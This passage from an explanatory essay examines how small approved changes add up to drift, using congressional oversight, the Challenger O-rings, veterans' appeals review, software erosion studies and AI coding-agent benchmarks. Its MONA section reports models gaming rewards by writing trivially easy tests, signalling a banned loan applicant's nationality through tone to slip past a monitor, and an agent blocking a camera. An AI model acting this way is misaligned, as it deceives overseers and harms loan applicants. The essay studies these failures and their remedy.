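Since correction afterwards is so difficult, legislators try to shape an agency's decisions in advance, for example by making it announce its plans and hear from the people affected. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by the same three scholars under the joint name McNollgast, describes such procedures as a way to protect Congress's influence over agencies. This work is mostly theory, and it explains how drift can survive once it has happened but not how often it happens.

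### Complaints instead of inspections

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argue that Congress is making a reasonable choice between two methods of oversight, rather than neglecting its job, when it inspects only a small part of what agencies do. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's actions on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they give people ways to complain and step in when somebody does. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that complaints take legislators almost no effort, and that an agency that expects them may behave better before anyone complains.

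Fire alarms probably work well when an agency suddenly cancels a benefit that an organised group depends on. Slow changes are harder to catch this way. Suppose the furniture firm's customers successfully return 1,000 items in January, and one in ten customers whose legitimate return fails will complain. Each of the 40 edits then adds at most ten failures and one complaint a month. An employee can refund that customer, apologise and close the case. By December, 331 returns a month fail that would have succeeded in January, and about 33 customers complain. The firm could notice the problem from that total, but only if someone adds up the complaints instead of settling them one at a time.

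Some drift produces no complaints because the people affected benefit from it. Cameron and Gordon compare an agency's clients to students, who protest unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Clients likewise complain when an official denies them a benefit but not when an official grants one by mistake. If the 40 edits had each made refunds a little too generous, the firm would have steadily lost money and its customers would have had no reason to complain.

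People also complain when something falls short of what they expect, and a customer who first bought a sofa in November never saw the January policy. The baseline therefore shifts for the people who are supposed to raise the alarm, as it does for reviewers. Too many complaints can also be a problem. Cameron and Gordon discuss research on American courts, where a dissenting vote can alert a higher court to a bad ruling. If a judge dissents too readily, the higher court may learn to ignore those dissents.

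McCubbins and Schwartz might answer that legislators care about what their constituents want now, so drift that bothers nobody isn't much of a failure. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes, reports their related argument that legislative goals are often so vague that nobody can detect a violation until a third party objects. This is a fair defence of using complaints to keep voters satisfied, but a weaker defence of using them to keep an agency or a rulebook close to what somebody originally decided.

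### The Challenger's O-rings

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments. Each joint between segments had a primary and a secondary seal, both rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick. In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings at all.

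NASA reviewed the space shuttle's solid rocket motors before every flight. Thiokol's engineers had to report anything unexpected from earlier flights and justify flying again, first to their own managers and then to several levels of NASA. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident traced how these reviews handled the O-ring damage.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
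| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Engineers blamed holes in the protective putty and looked for better ways to apply it |
| February 1984 | Hot gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with more erosion than the predicted maximum, so reviewers accepted the risk |
| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
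| April 1985 | Gas burned past a primary ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the secondary ring | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Whenever damage appeared, engineers investigated it, ran tests, found reasons to think the joint would still seal, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. The next review started from that record, so engineers came to expect damage they would once have counted as a failure. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

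The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to the reasoning in these reviews. Managers had cited a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman pointed out that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could rely on the remaining two thirds as a safety margin.

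Another change may have made the damage worse. Technicians checked that the rings sat properly by pumping gas into the space between them, and over several years NASA raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The better test and the putty that shielded the rings were each sensible, but the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas through. The commission found that damage became more frequent after the pressure increases.

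Very cold weather was forecast for the launch, and the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission called the decision process flawed and found that NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection. On this view, the last review was bad and better reviewers would have stopped the launch. Vaughan puts more weight on the earlier reviews. The engineers were arguing against their own previous findings that the joint was acceptable, and their data on cold looked weak by the standards those findings had set.

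#### Could anyone have seen it in advance?

The drift looks obvious in the table partly because the table leaves out the many other problems NASA was tracking, most of which never destroyed a shuttle. The damage also did not grow steadily. Until Challenger, the deepest erosion anyone had found in the type of joint that later failed was the 0.053 inches from 1981. Vaughan accepts much of this and argues that the warnings looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them.

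The evidence also has a selection problem, because scholars write more long books about organisations that relaxed a standard and then had a disaster than about organisations that were right to relax one. NASA had come to accept foam strikes during launch in the years before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. This is a second example of the pattern, but again people looked for the pattern only after the accident. We can't use these cases to estimate how often relaxing a standard ends badly.

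I don't think hindsight explains everything, though.

In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could lead to deaths. The commission also compared flights using data available before the launch. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. Before the launch, managers had looked only at the flights with damage. Those flights had taken place in both cold and warm weather, so the managers had seen no clear link with temperature.

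If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. That is strong evidence, but somewhat weaker for someone who doesn't yet know to look at temperature, because checking 20 unrelated variables would give about a 6% chance of finding at least one pattern this striking by luck. So an engineer who compared all the flights in 1985 could probably have found a good reason to delay a cold launch, though not proof that the joint would fail.

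### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans whose claims for disability payments and other benefits have failed. Historically, about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. From 1998 the Board ran a quality review programme in which a team of experienced staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge and suggested a correction before the decision went out.

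Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the programme was a natural experiment. If review helped, the court should have sent back ("remanded") fewer of the reviewed decisions than of the others. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020), whose lead author had been chief of the review office, made this comparison with data on more than 500,000 cases and found that reviewed cases did no better. A companion paper by the same four researchers, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), covers 2003 to 2016, when the Board sampled 5–10% of drafts. Its estimates are precise and show no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

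Over the same period the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them.

These two figures could both be right, because veterans don't appeal at random. If they appeal 4,000 of 50,000 decisions, the court returns 3,000, and all the other decisions are sound, the Board has an accuracy of 94% and a remand rate of 75%. But then a review team that applied the court's standard would have caught most of the 3,000, and the court would have returned few of the decisions the team passed. Two of the researchers compared the team and the court more directly in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford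 Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). For the same decisions, the review team found defective reasoning at one sixth of the court's rate.

The team's standard explains much of the gap. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that reviewers look only for errors the Board regards as "undebatable". Most of the review attorneys and their chief have to agree before they notify the judge, who may ignore the advice, and nobody at the Board tracks whether the judge does. Part of the narrowing was a response to recommendations GAO made in 2002, after which the Board stopped counting errors that could not lead the court to reverse or return a decision. Ho and colleagues are more critical of the programme overall, concluding from internal records that it probably failed by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting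 a high accuracy rate.

Even a more willing judge could have fixed only the errors the team reported. A team that flags 6% of drafts can change at most 6% of the decisions it reads. If a much larger share of decisions is poorly explained, most of those would stay that way even if judges responded perfectly to every memo.

The gap has lasted. For fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled decisions under the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Curda reports that between fiscal years 2019 and 2022 the court sent back, fully or partly, over 80% of the cases it received. About three quarters of the recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations.

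Board officials reply that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, which gives the court wide discretion to find fault. The veteran's representative and the department's lawyers also agree to send many cases back before any of the court's judges has examined them. Ridgway (2018) notes that both agency officials and veterans' advocates have long been hostile to the court's high remand rate. So the remand rate isn't a clean measure of the Board's mistakes. The main experiment doesn't need a clean measure, because it applies the same one to reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

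None of this is direct evidence of drift, since the researchers did not measure whether decisions moved in some direction over the years. Haste also caused some of the Board's trouble. SIEPR reports that judges had to decide 25–30 cases a week, often with thousands of pages of exhibits, and that one judge described signing decisions that would have been unacceptable in earlier years. The experiment is more informative about a remedy, since an organisation can add a second expert review of individual decisions, average the verdicts into a reassuring number, and still learn little about the decisions as a whole.

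The Board does not assess whether its judges decide similar cases alike, which nobody can tell by reading decisions one at a time. GAO made four recommendations in 2023, and the Board rejected only the one to study consistency.

### How this compares with approving AI suggestions

The reviewer of a pull request is in much the same position as a Thiokol engineer before a flight. Each answers a narrow question, such as whether this change works or whether this ring will seal, by comparison with what colleagues accepted last time. Tests and careful analysis improve the answer but don't widen the question. The team at the Board had the same difficulty, although its standard was fixed rather than moving. It could correctly find no undebatable error in a draft whose explanation was still poor.

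Responsibility is divided at the furniture firm, as it was in the earlier cases. In Ithaca nobody represented the people who wanted a train in winter, and at NASA the engineers' objection never reached the senior officials. At the firm, one employee approves the rule about order numbers and another approves the change to the emails. But managers with authority over both can reverse a decision without a president's signature or 5,000 pledges. Drift at a firm should therefore be easier to undo than most of the drift described above, provided that someone finds it and other work doesn't yet depend on it.

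AI suggestions arrive much faster than shuttle flights did. The shuttle flew 24 times in the five years before the accident, and engineers had weeks or months to study the boosters between most flights. The furniture firm approves 40 suggestions a day. A customer's complaint or a slow month of sales may take weeks to reach anyone, and by then the firm has made hundreds of further changes, some of which may build on the faulty ones. But the firm can also produce corrections quickly, which NASA could not do with a booster joint.

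Another difference is that a single AI system can skew every draft the same way, whereas the Board had about 90 judges with their own habits, and the travellers in Ithaca had many different reasons for driving. A pooled sample can reveal such a skew, but the Board's experience suggests that finding an independent standard to judge the sample by is harder than making it large enough. Its team read 1,779 decisions in 2022, which was plenty, but had no such standard. A firm that lets its AI system's own developer grade the sample could easily make the same mistake.

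AI-assisted work has its clearest advantage in record-keeping. Curda reports that the Board lost its original error data for two fiscal years and couldn't explain why two versions of other data disagreed. Ho and colleagues needed freedom of information requests to see how the programme worked. A software team's log of changes is usually complete, but someone still has to use it. The Board already held the case records that showed its quality review wasn't working, and the programme had been running for about twenty years when outside researchers published the result.

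## Records of software before AI: reviewed changes and decaying structure

Researchers have studied software teams' records since long before AI tools wrote any of the changes. They have often found programs that became steadily harder to modify, even though each change did what its author wanted.

### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Manny Lehman began publishing his "laws of software evolution" with Laszlo Belady in the 1970s. The law of continuing change, as summarised in *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), is that people have to keep adapting a program or its users become less satisfied with it. The law of increasing complexity is that those adaptations make the program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. New features add parts, and the parts come to depend on one another. A team that keeps its users happy therefore also has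 to keep tidying the code.

The early data mostly fit Lehman's expectations, but *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* points out that most came from companies' private code, often from a single system or a handful. Open-source projects look less uniform. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a group of 17 projects whose structural complexity fell over time, including 11 where it fell while the program grew. Lehman also expected growth to be statistically smooth. The open-source data in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) mostly don't fit that expectation, although Lehman had allowed that the pattern might depend on how people built software at the time.

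The 17 projects don't refute the law of increasing complexity, because the law makes an exception when someone works to limit complexity, and someone may have done that work here. This exception makes the law very hard to refute. I would treat it as a claim that complexity grows by default, at no specified rate.

### Erosion, drift and ageing

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) describes two ways a program's structure gets worse. Architectural erosion comes from changes that violate the design, which the paper compares to removing a load-bearing wall. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the design. It causes fewer disasters but makes the structure less coherent, so later developers can't easily see the design's rules and break them more often. Researchers now commonly use "architecture erosion" for both, meaning any growing gap between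 a program's intended and actual structure.

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two ways a program can age even though its text doesn't wear out. The first is that its owners fail to update it. Parnas's first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second comes from updating, when people who don't know the original design concept change the program in ways that contradict it. Parnas calls this "ignorant surgery." Anyone who wants to understand the program must then learn both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand it.

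This is aggregate illegibility, but with a cause that was absent in the case of the returns policy, where the staff who made the edits understood what the policy was for. Parnas was giving a conference talk based on experience, and his evidence is anecdotal, such as products with more than 2,000 known bugs that nobody had repaired. The talk explains how programs decay much better than it shows how often they do.

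### A shortcut in five changes

Suppose the furniture firm's program has a stock module, and its designers made a rule that only this module reads the table of stock levels. Other parts of the program get stock figures by calling the module, so the stock team can rearrange the table without breaking anything else.

- **January:** The product page needs a "nearly sold out" banner. Asking the stock module is slow, so the author reads the table directly. The reviewer knows the rule but allows an exception, because a wrong figure would only misplace a banner.
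- **March:** Another developer needs stock levels for delivery estimates, finds the product page's code and copies it.
- **May:** Somebody notices the duplicate code and moves it into a shared function, which returns an item's whole row from the table. The reviewer is glad to see the duplication go.
- **August:** The checkout switches to the shared function, which is faster and also supplies the shelf number for the packing slip. All the tests pass.
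- **November:** The firm opens a second warehouse, so an item can have two shelves and two counts. A new table layout would break the product page, the delivery estimates and the checkout. The stock team therefore keeps the old table, adds a second one, and writes code that copies the combined totals back into the old one.

Every change works and was made for a good reason, but the shortcut is now the normal route. The next person to work on stock has to learn the rule, the exception to it and the copying code. In Perry and Wolf's terms, the January change was erosion. By August the rule had become so obscure that a developer looking for the usual way to get a stock level would have found the shortcut. The May change reduced duplication, a common measure of code quality, but made the shortcut easier to use.

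Even with an hour to review any one of these changes, a reviewer might have made the same decision. The best chance for a different outcome was in January, when the reviewer could have suggested adding a fast, approximate figure to the stock module itself. To think of that, the reviewer would have needed to know the rule's purpose as well as the rule itself.

### Naur's argument about theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought this kind of knowledge was the main product of programming. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that programmers build a "theory" of their program, a term borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur held that nobody can write all of this down, because it depends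 on recognising similarities between situations that no list of criteria captures.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A built it, and group B later worked on extending it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B had the full program text, extensive design notes and group A's advice, and it sent its proposed extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, group A saw immediately that group B had overlooked facilities already in the design, even though the notes discussed them at length. Group B had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous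 additions had made it entirely ineffective.

While group A was involved, reviewing individual proposals protected the whole program well. Naur doesn't say whether the later programmers reviewed each other's work, but on his account it would have helped little. A well-fitted change and a clumsy patch can make a program behave identically, and only someone with the theory can tell them apart. A reviewer without it can understand every line of a change and confirm that it works, but have no basis for judging what it does to the design. If the programmer making the change doesn't have the theory either, Naur calls the program dead. It may run usefully for years, but nobody can modify it intelligently.

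Naur's evidence is a couple of cases from his own experience and that of acquaintances, without measurements. He also overstates his conclusion. He calls it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone, then allows that a team might revive a program at great cost and end up with a somewhat different theory. Parnas was more hopeful about documents and wanted precise, mathematical ones, though he expected even those to be imperfect.

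The milder claim, that people learn a design mainly by working with those who know it, seems right to me. It means that staff turnover puts that knowledge at risk even where every change gets a careful review. Some teams have reported a similar loss of shared understanding since they began using AI tools.

### What reviewers comment on

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, but only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logic, such as a wrong condition, and six concerned high-level problems. Code improvements, which covered style, readability and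 unused code, made up 29% of all comments.

A count of comments can't show how many high-level problems reviewers missed, since there may have been few to find. The survey gives a better reason to suspect that they missed some. Eighty-two percent of the programmers said that feedback from reviewers who already know the files is different, mainly in being deeper and more likely to concern the approach. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change. These findings fit Naur's argument, though they rest on programmers' impressions of each other.

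Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied code review at Google in *Modern Code Review*. They analysed logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. Any of the five stock changes could be that small. Only two of the 44 respondents said that comments on their latest change had found a bug, yet all 44 considered code review valuable. The employee who introduced code review there mainly wanted developers to write code that others could understand. Reviewers also get to know code they haven't written, so review may spread the theory that Naur thought a program needs. Interviewees disagreed, however, about whether design should be discussed in code review.

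When reviewers notice structural damage, the code's authors usually respond. In *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) examined reviews from 2014 to 2018 in Nova and Neutron, two large parts of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack. They searched about 309,000 review comments for words such as "violation" and "duplicated", then read the 20,211 matches and a random sample of 1,063 other comments. They found 502 comments about signs of erosion, in 472 discussions. The most common signs were violations of the intended design, duplicate functions, and circular dependencies between components.

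These 502 comments are 2.4% of those the researchers read, but the keyword search inflates that share. Seven of the 1,063 random comments concerned erosion. If that rate holds for all comments without keywords, about 0.8% of all comments concerned erosion. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from only seven comments.

Li and colleagues count 423 of the 472 discussions (90%) as addressed, including 111 changes that developers abandoned. Most of the abandoned changes had failed automated tests and might have gone no further anyway. Developers fixed the problem in 312 of the 361 changes that were merged (86%). A reviewer who had called the January shortcut a violation would probably have got it changed.

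Discussions of erosion also became rarer over the five years, in number and as a share of comments. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture was stabilising. They may well be right, but discussions would also have become rarer if reviewers had grown used to shortcuts and stopped mentioning them, much as NASA's engineers came to expect damaged O-rings.

### What approved changes did to the code

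Measuring the code itself avoids this difficulty. In *How Does Modern Code Review Impact Software Design Degradation?*, Uchôa, Barbosa and colleagues (2020) ran a detection tool on seven open-source Java systems before and after 14,971 changes that passed review. The tool counts "smells", patterns that often indicate poor design. Coarse smells concern the structure of whole classes (large units of code), and fine smells concern smaller pieces, such as an overlong method.

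| Effect of the approved change | Coarse smells | Fine smells |
|---|---|---|
| Count rose | 33% | 47% |
| Count fell | 12% | 15% |
| No change | 55% | 38% |

For both kinds, about three times as many changes raised the count of smells as lowered it. The researchers didn't adjust the count for the amount of code, and a program that doubles in size at constant quality will have twice as many smells. The table therefore shows that smells accumulated despite review, but not that the average page of code got worse.

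Uchôa and colleagues classified a subset of 1,779 reviews by hand. Coarse smells rose in 50% of the reviews that aimed to improve the design and 58% of the others. They also rose in 65% of the reviews in which people discussed design, compared with 51% of those without such discussion. The researchers suspect that badly structured code attracts the discussion, which is more plausible than the discussion harming the design.

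One review in the study went through 22 revisions. The reviewers concentrated on whether the change worked, on side effects and on tests. After 16 revisions, one reviewer objected to a design choice but didn't insist when the author disagreed. Code smells in the two main files rose from 60 to 73, even though the review was careful and its participants had sensible priorities for a change that had to work.

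### Large systems that have lasted

Many large programs have nevertheless remained workable for many years under per-change review. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has grown since 1991, and its developers still review patches individually. By the time of Sadowski and colleagues' study, more than 25,000 Google developers were making over 20,000 changes each working day, mostly in one shared codebase. Neither project has stalled, which suggests that small reviewed changes don't inevitably make a program unmanageable.

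These projects had much more than review, though. At Google, an owner of the affected code has to write or approve each change, and someone has to check that it meets the company's readability standards. Automated tools look for common problems, and teams can add checks that block a change if it breaks their own rules, unless the developer explicitly overrides them. The Linux kernel lists maintainers for its various parts, and developers who change an internal interface also update the code that uses it. Nova's developers removed obsolete code and restructured modules to get rid of circular dependencies. In 2014, they also began reviewing written specifications for larger features separately from the code, so the later decline in erosion comments can't be credited to review of individual changes alone.

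It's hard to tell how much each practice contributed because these projects used several at once and nobody randomly assigned them. There is some evidence that review itself helps. Morales, McIntosh and Khomh (2015) studied three open-source projects in *Do Code Review Practices Impact Design Quality?* According to a summary by Uchôa and colleagues, they found more smells in components where review covered less of the code and fewer people took part. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) reports that active reviews more often reduce smells, but mostly as a side effect of requests about other matters. Neither result shows what would happen if a project lost its owners but continued to review changes.

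Naur's compiler comes closest to such a case. Its later programmers had the code and the documents but no longer had guidance from group A, the original developers, and the compiler's structure decayed. A single example isn't conclusive, but this one suggests that people who know the design are harder to replace than documents about it.

Some of the designers' knowledge is easy to automate. A check that stops code outside the stock module from reading the stock table would enforce their rule, and it would have blocked the January shortcut until somebody overrode the check or found another way. The designers could write that check in an afternoon, but checks like it work only for rules they can state precisely. Someone would still need to notice when a change obeys all the rules but fits the design badly.

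## Controlled experiments on AI agents and on people who accept AI suggestions

Experimenters can make small-scale comparisons that were impossible with Naur's compiler, because nobody could rerun its history with the original designers still in charge. They can start 15 AI models on the same task, or give an AI assistant to some writers and not to others, and compare the results. The experiments on AI agents follow a program as it grows but have no human reviewer. In the experiments on people, someone does accept or reject suggestions, but usually for a single session.

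### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, an AI agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it wrote last time, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe how the program should behave and leave its internal structure to the agent.

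One problem is to build a tool that searches code. The first version has to handle only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version saves time at the start but has to redo much of the work later.

To measure erosion, Orlanski and colleagues start with each function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decision points in it plus one. They combine this with the function's length:

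mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in complicated functions:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the furniture firm's delivery program has one large function with a CC of 16 and 25 lines, so its mass is 16 × 5 = 80. It also has four small functions, each with a CC of 5, 16 lines and a mass of 20. The large function holds half the total mass, so erosion is 0.5. If a developer adds a feature to the large function, its CC might rise to 21 and its length to 36 lines, which would raise erosion to 126/206, or 0.61. Putting the feature in a fifth small function instead would lower erosion to 80/180, or 0.44. Both versions could behave identically, and a reviewer could easily follow either.

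The formula captures only one symptom of architecture erosion. The shortcut to the firm's stock table, for example, would barely affect it.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated, rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13. The function grew more complex at every checkpoint, and after eight checkpoints it had 240 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

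For comparison, the researchers measured 13,667 commits (saved changes) from 473 open-source Python repositories.

| | AI agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row is hard to interpret because the steps differ. An agent's step is a whole set of new features, while a repository's step is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, which could contain a small fix or months of work. The benchmark's programs are also new, while people have kept working on the repositories. The difference in average erosion is more reliable, though part of it could also come from the programs' age.

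#### Better instructions

Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling the agents to write better code. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan first. According to the paper's abstract, such guidance lowers initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third. In the detailed results, the largest reduction in verbosity is 34.8%, close to the abstract's figure, but the largest reduction in erosion is much higher, at 62.3%.

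| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, list of bad habits | Checkpoints passed, plain prompt | Checkpoints passed, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the list, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion on average than the human repositories. But their programs started from a better level and then mostly got worse at about the usual rate, as they would if each step had a systematic tilt. The prompts didn't slow the decay in most of the combinations tested. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it had the list, a single paragraph of advice. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

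#### How much the benchmark bears on reviewed work

No person reviewed any of these steps, and a competent reviewer would have sent many of them back. The best model passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. This standard is strict, because all tests from earlier checkpoints must also pass and one missed edge case means failure. On tests of the core functions alone, the best model passed 67% of checkpoints. Even so, the experiment mixes structural decay with ordinary mistakes, so it can't show how much decay would remain if every step had been sound.

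It's also unclear how much the erosion mattered. It had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (about −0.02), and its correlation with that checkpoint's cost was 0.17. Program length predicted cost much better, with a correlation of 0.50. Complicated functions may cause more trouble for people than for agents, but this experiment didn't require anyone to read them.

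AI companies have since released much stronger coding models, and the trend among the 15 earlier models isn't enough to predict how the new ones would do. Average erosion fell across successive GPT models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. Over roughly the same period, it rose slightly across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, from 0.70 to 0.76. More capable models can evidently write better-structured code, but they didn't always do so.

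### Broken tests or bad structure?

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a program can become harder to extend, poor structure and existing faults. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. The task, the agent and the tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the agent's earlier work.

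In one sequence, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. On the next task, the agent reused its own faulty logic and failed. The same agent succeeded on that task when it started from the developers' code.

Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when they also had to keep all the earlier tests passing. Most of this gap came from faults in the inherited code. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents almost never fixed those failures. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

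This supports per-action review, at least in the short run. "All earlier tests still pass" is an invariant, and in these sequences an agent whose code satisfied it did no worse than one that started from the developers' code. The researchers hid their tests from the agents, but a team that has such tests can run them before merging each change.

However, three tasks is a very short history. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and their developers' typical change modified 17 lines outside the tests. The data are consistent with a disadvantage of half a point after one or two changes, which could become large over a hundred changes if it kept adding up. Pan and colleagues have strong evidence against structural damage that immediately hampers the next agent, but much weaker evidence about damage that builds slowly.

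### When training rewards the path

The decay in these benchmarks looks accidental, because nobody set out to reward the agents for complicated functions or broken tests. Training that optimises across a series of steps can also lead the system toward a particular outcome. The system then takes early steps because of what they make possible later, and each step may still look fine to the person who approves it.

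Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this at Google DeepMind. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, with the form of process-based supervision called MONA. The two methods reinforce a step for different reasons:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the step's immediate reward, plus the expected rewards from all later steps.
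- MONA: the step's immediate reward, plus an overseer's approval, which is a prediction of how useful the step will be later.

Under MONA, a success at step ten does not reinforce step one. The system can still learn to take a first step whose benefit comes much later, but only if the overseer expected that benefit.

In the first test, an AI model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all have the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA-trained model earned lower rewards but wrote better code, although both models got the same feedback on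 each step.

The second test is closer to office work. A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Someone checking either summary alone might quibble with a phrase but would find no mention of nationality, because the pattern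 appears only when the two are compared. The MONA-trained model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

One run suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. In that run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

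The third test used a simple simulated grid. The agent was meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score by pushing both into the hole. The MONA-trained agent pushed in only one block.

#### Accidental and optimised drift

In a hypothetical case, the furniture firm could buy the system that drafts its returns policy from either of two suppliers. One supplier trained its system on reviewers' ratings of single edits, which gave it a slight preference for strict wording. The other used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward its system for lower refund costs at the end of each quarter. Both systems might propose the same 40 edits in the first year.

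The two systems would probably behave differently if the firm banned any further demands for photographs. The first would have no particular reason to make up the lost savings elsewhere, but the second might well start proposing shorter deadlines or a longer form, because its training favoured whatever lowered refunds and passed review. A firm that sees only the approved edits may find it hard to tell which system it has.

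MONA addresses the second supplier's problem by removing the reward for setting up later gains that the overseer didn't foresee. It does much less about the first supplier's problem, because an overseer who rates strict wording slightly too highly will still teach that preference one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this training. A system could have learned elsewhere to pursue longer plans.

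#### What the overseer has to foresee

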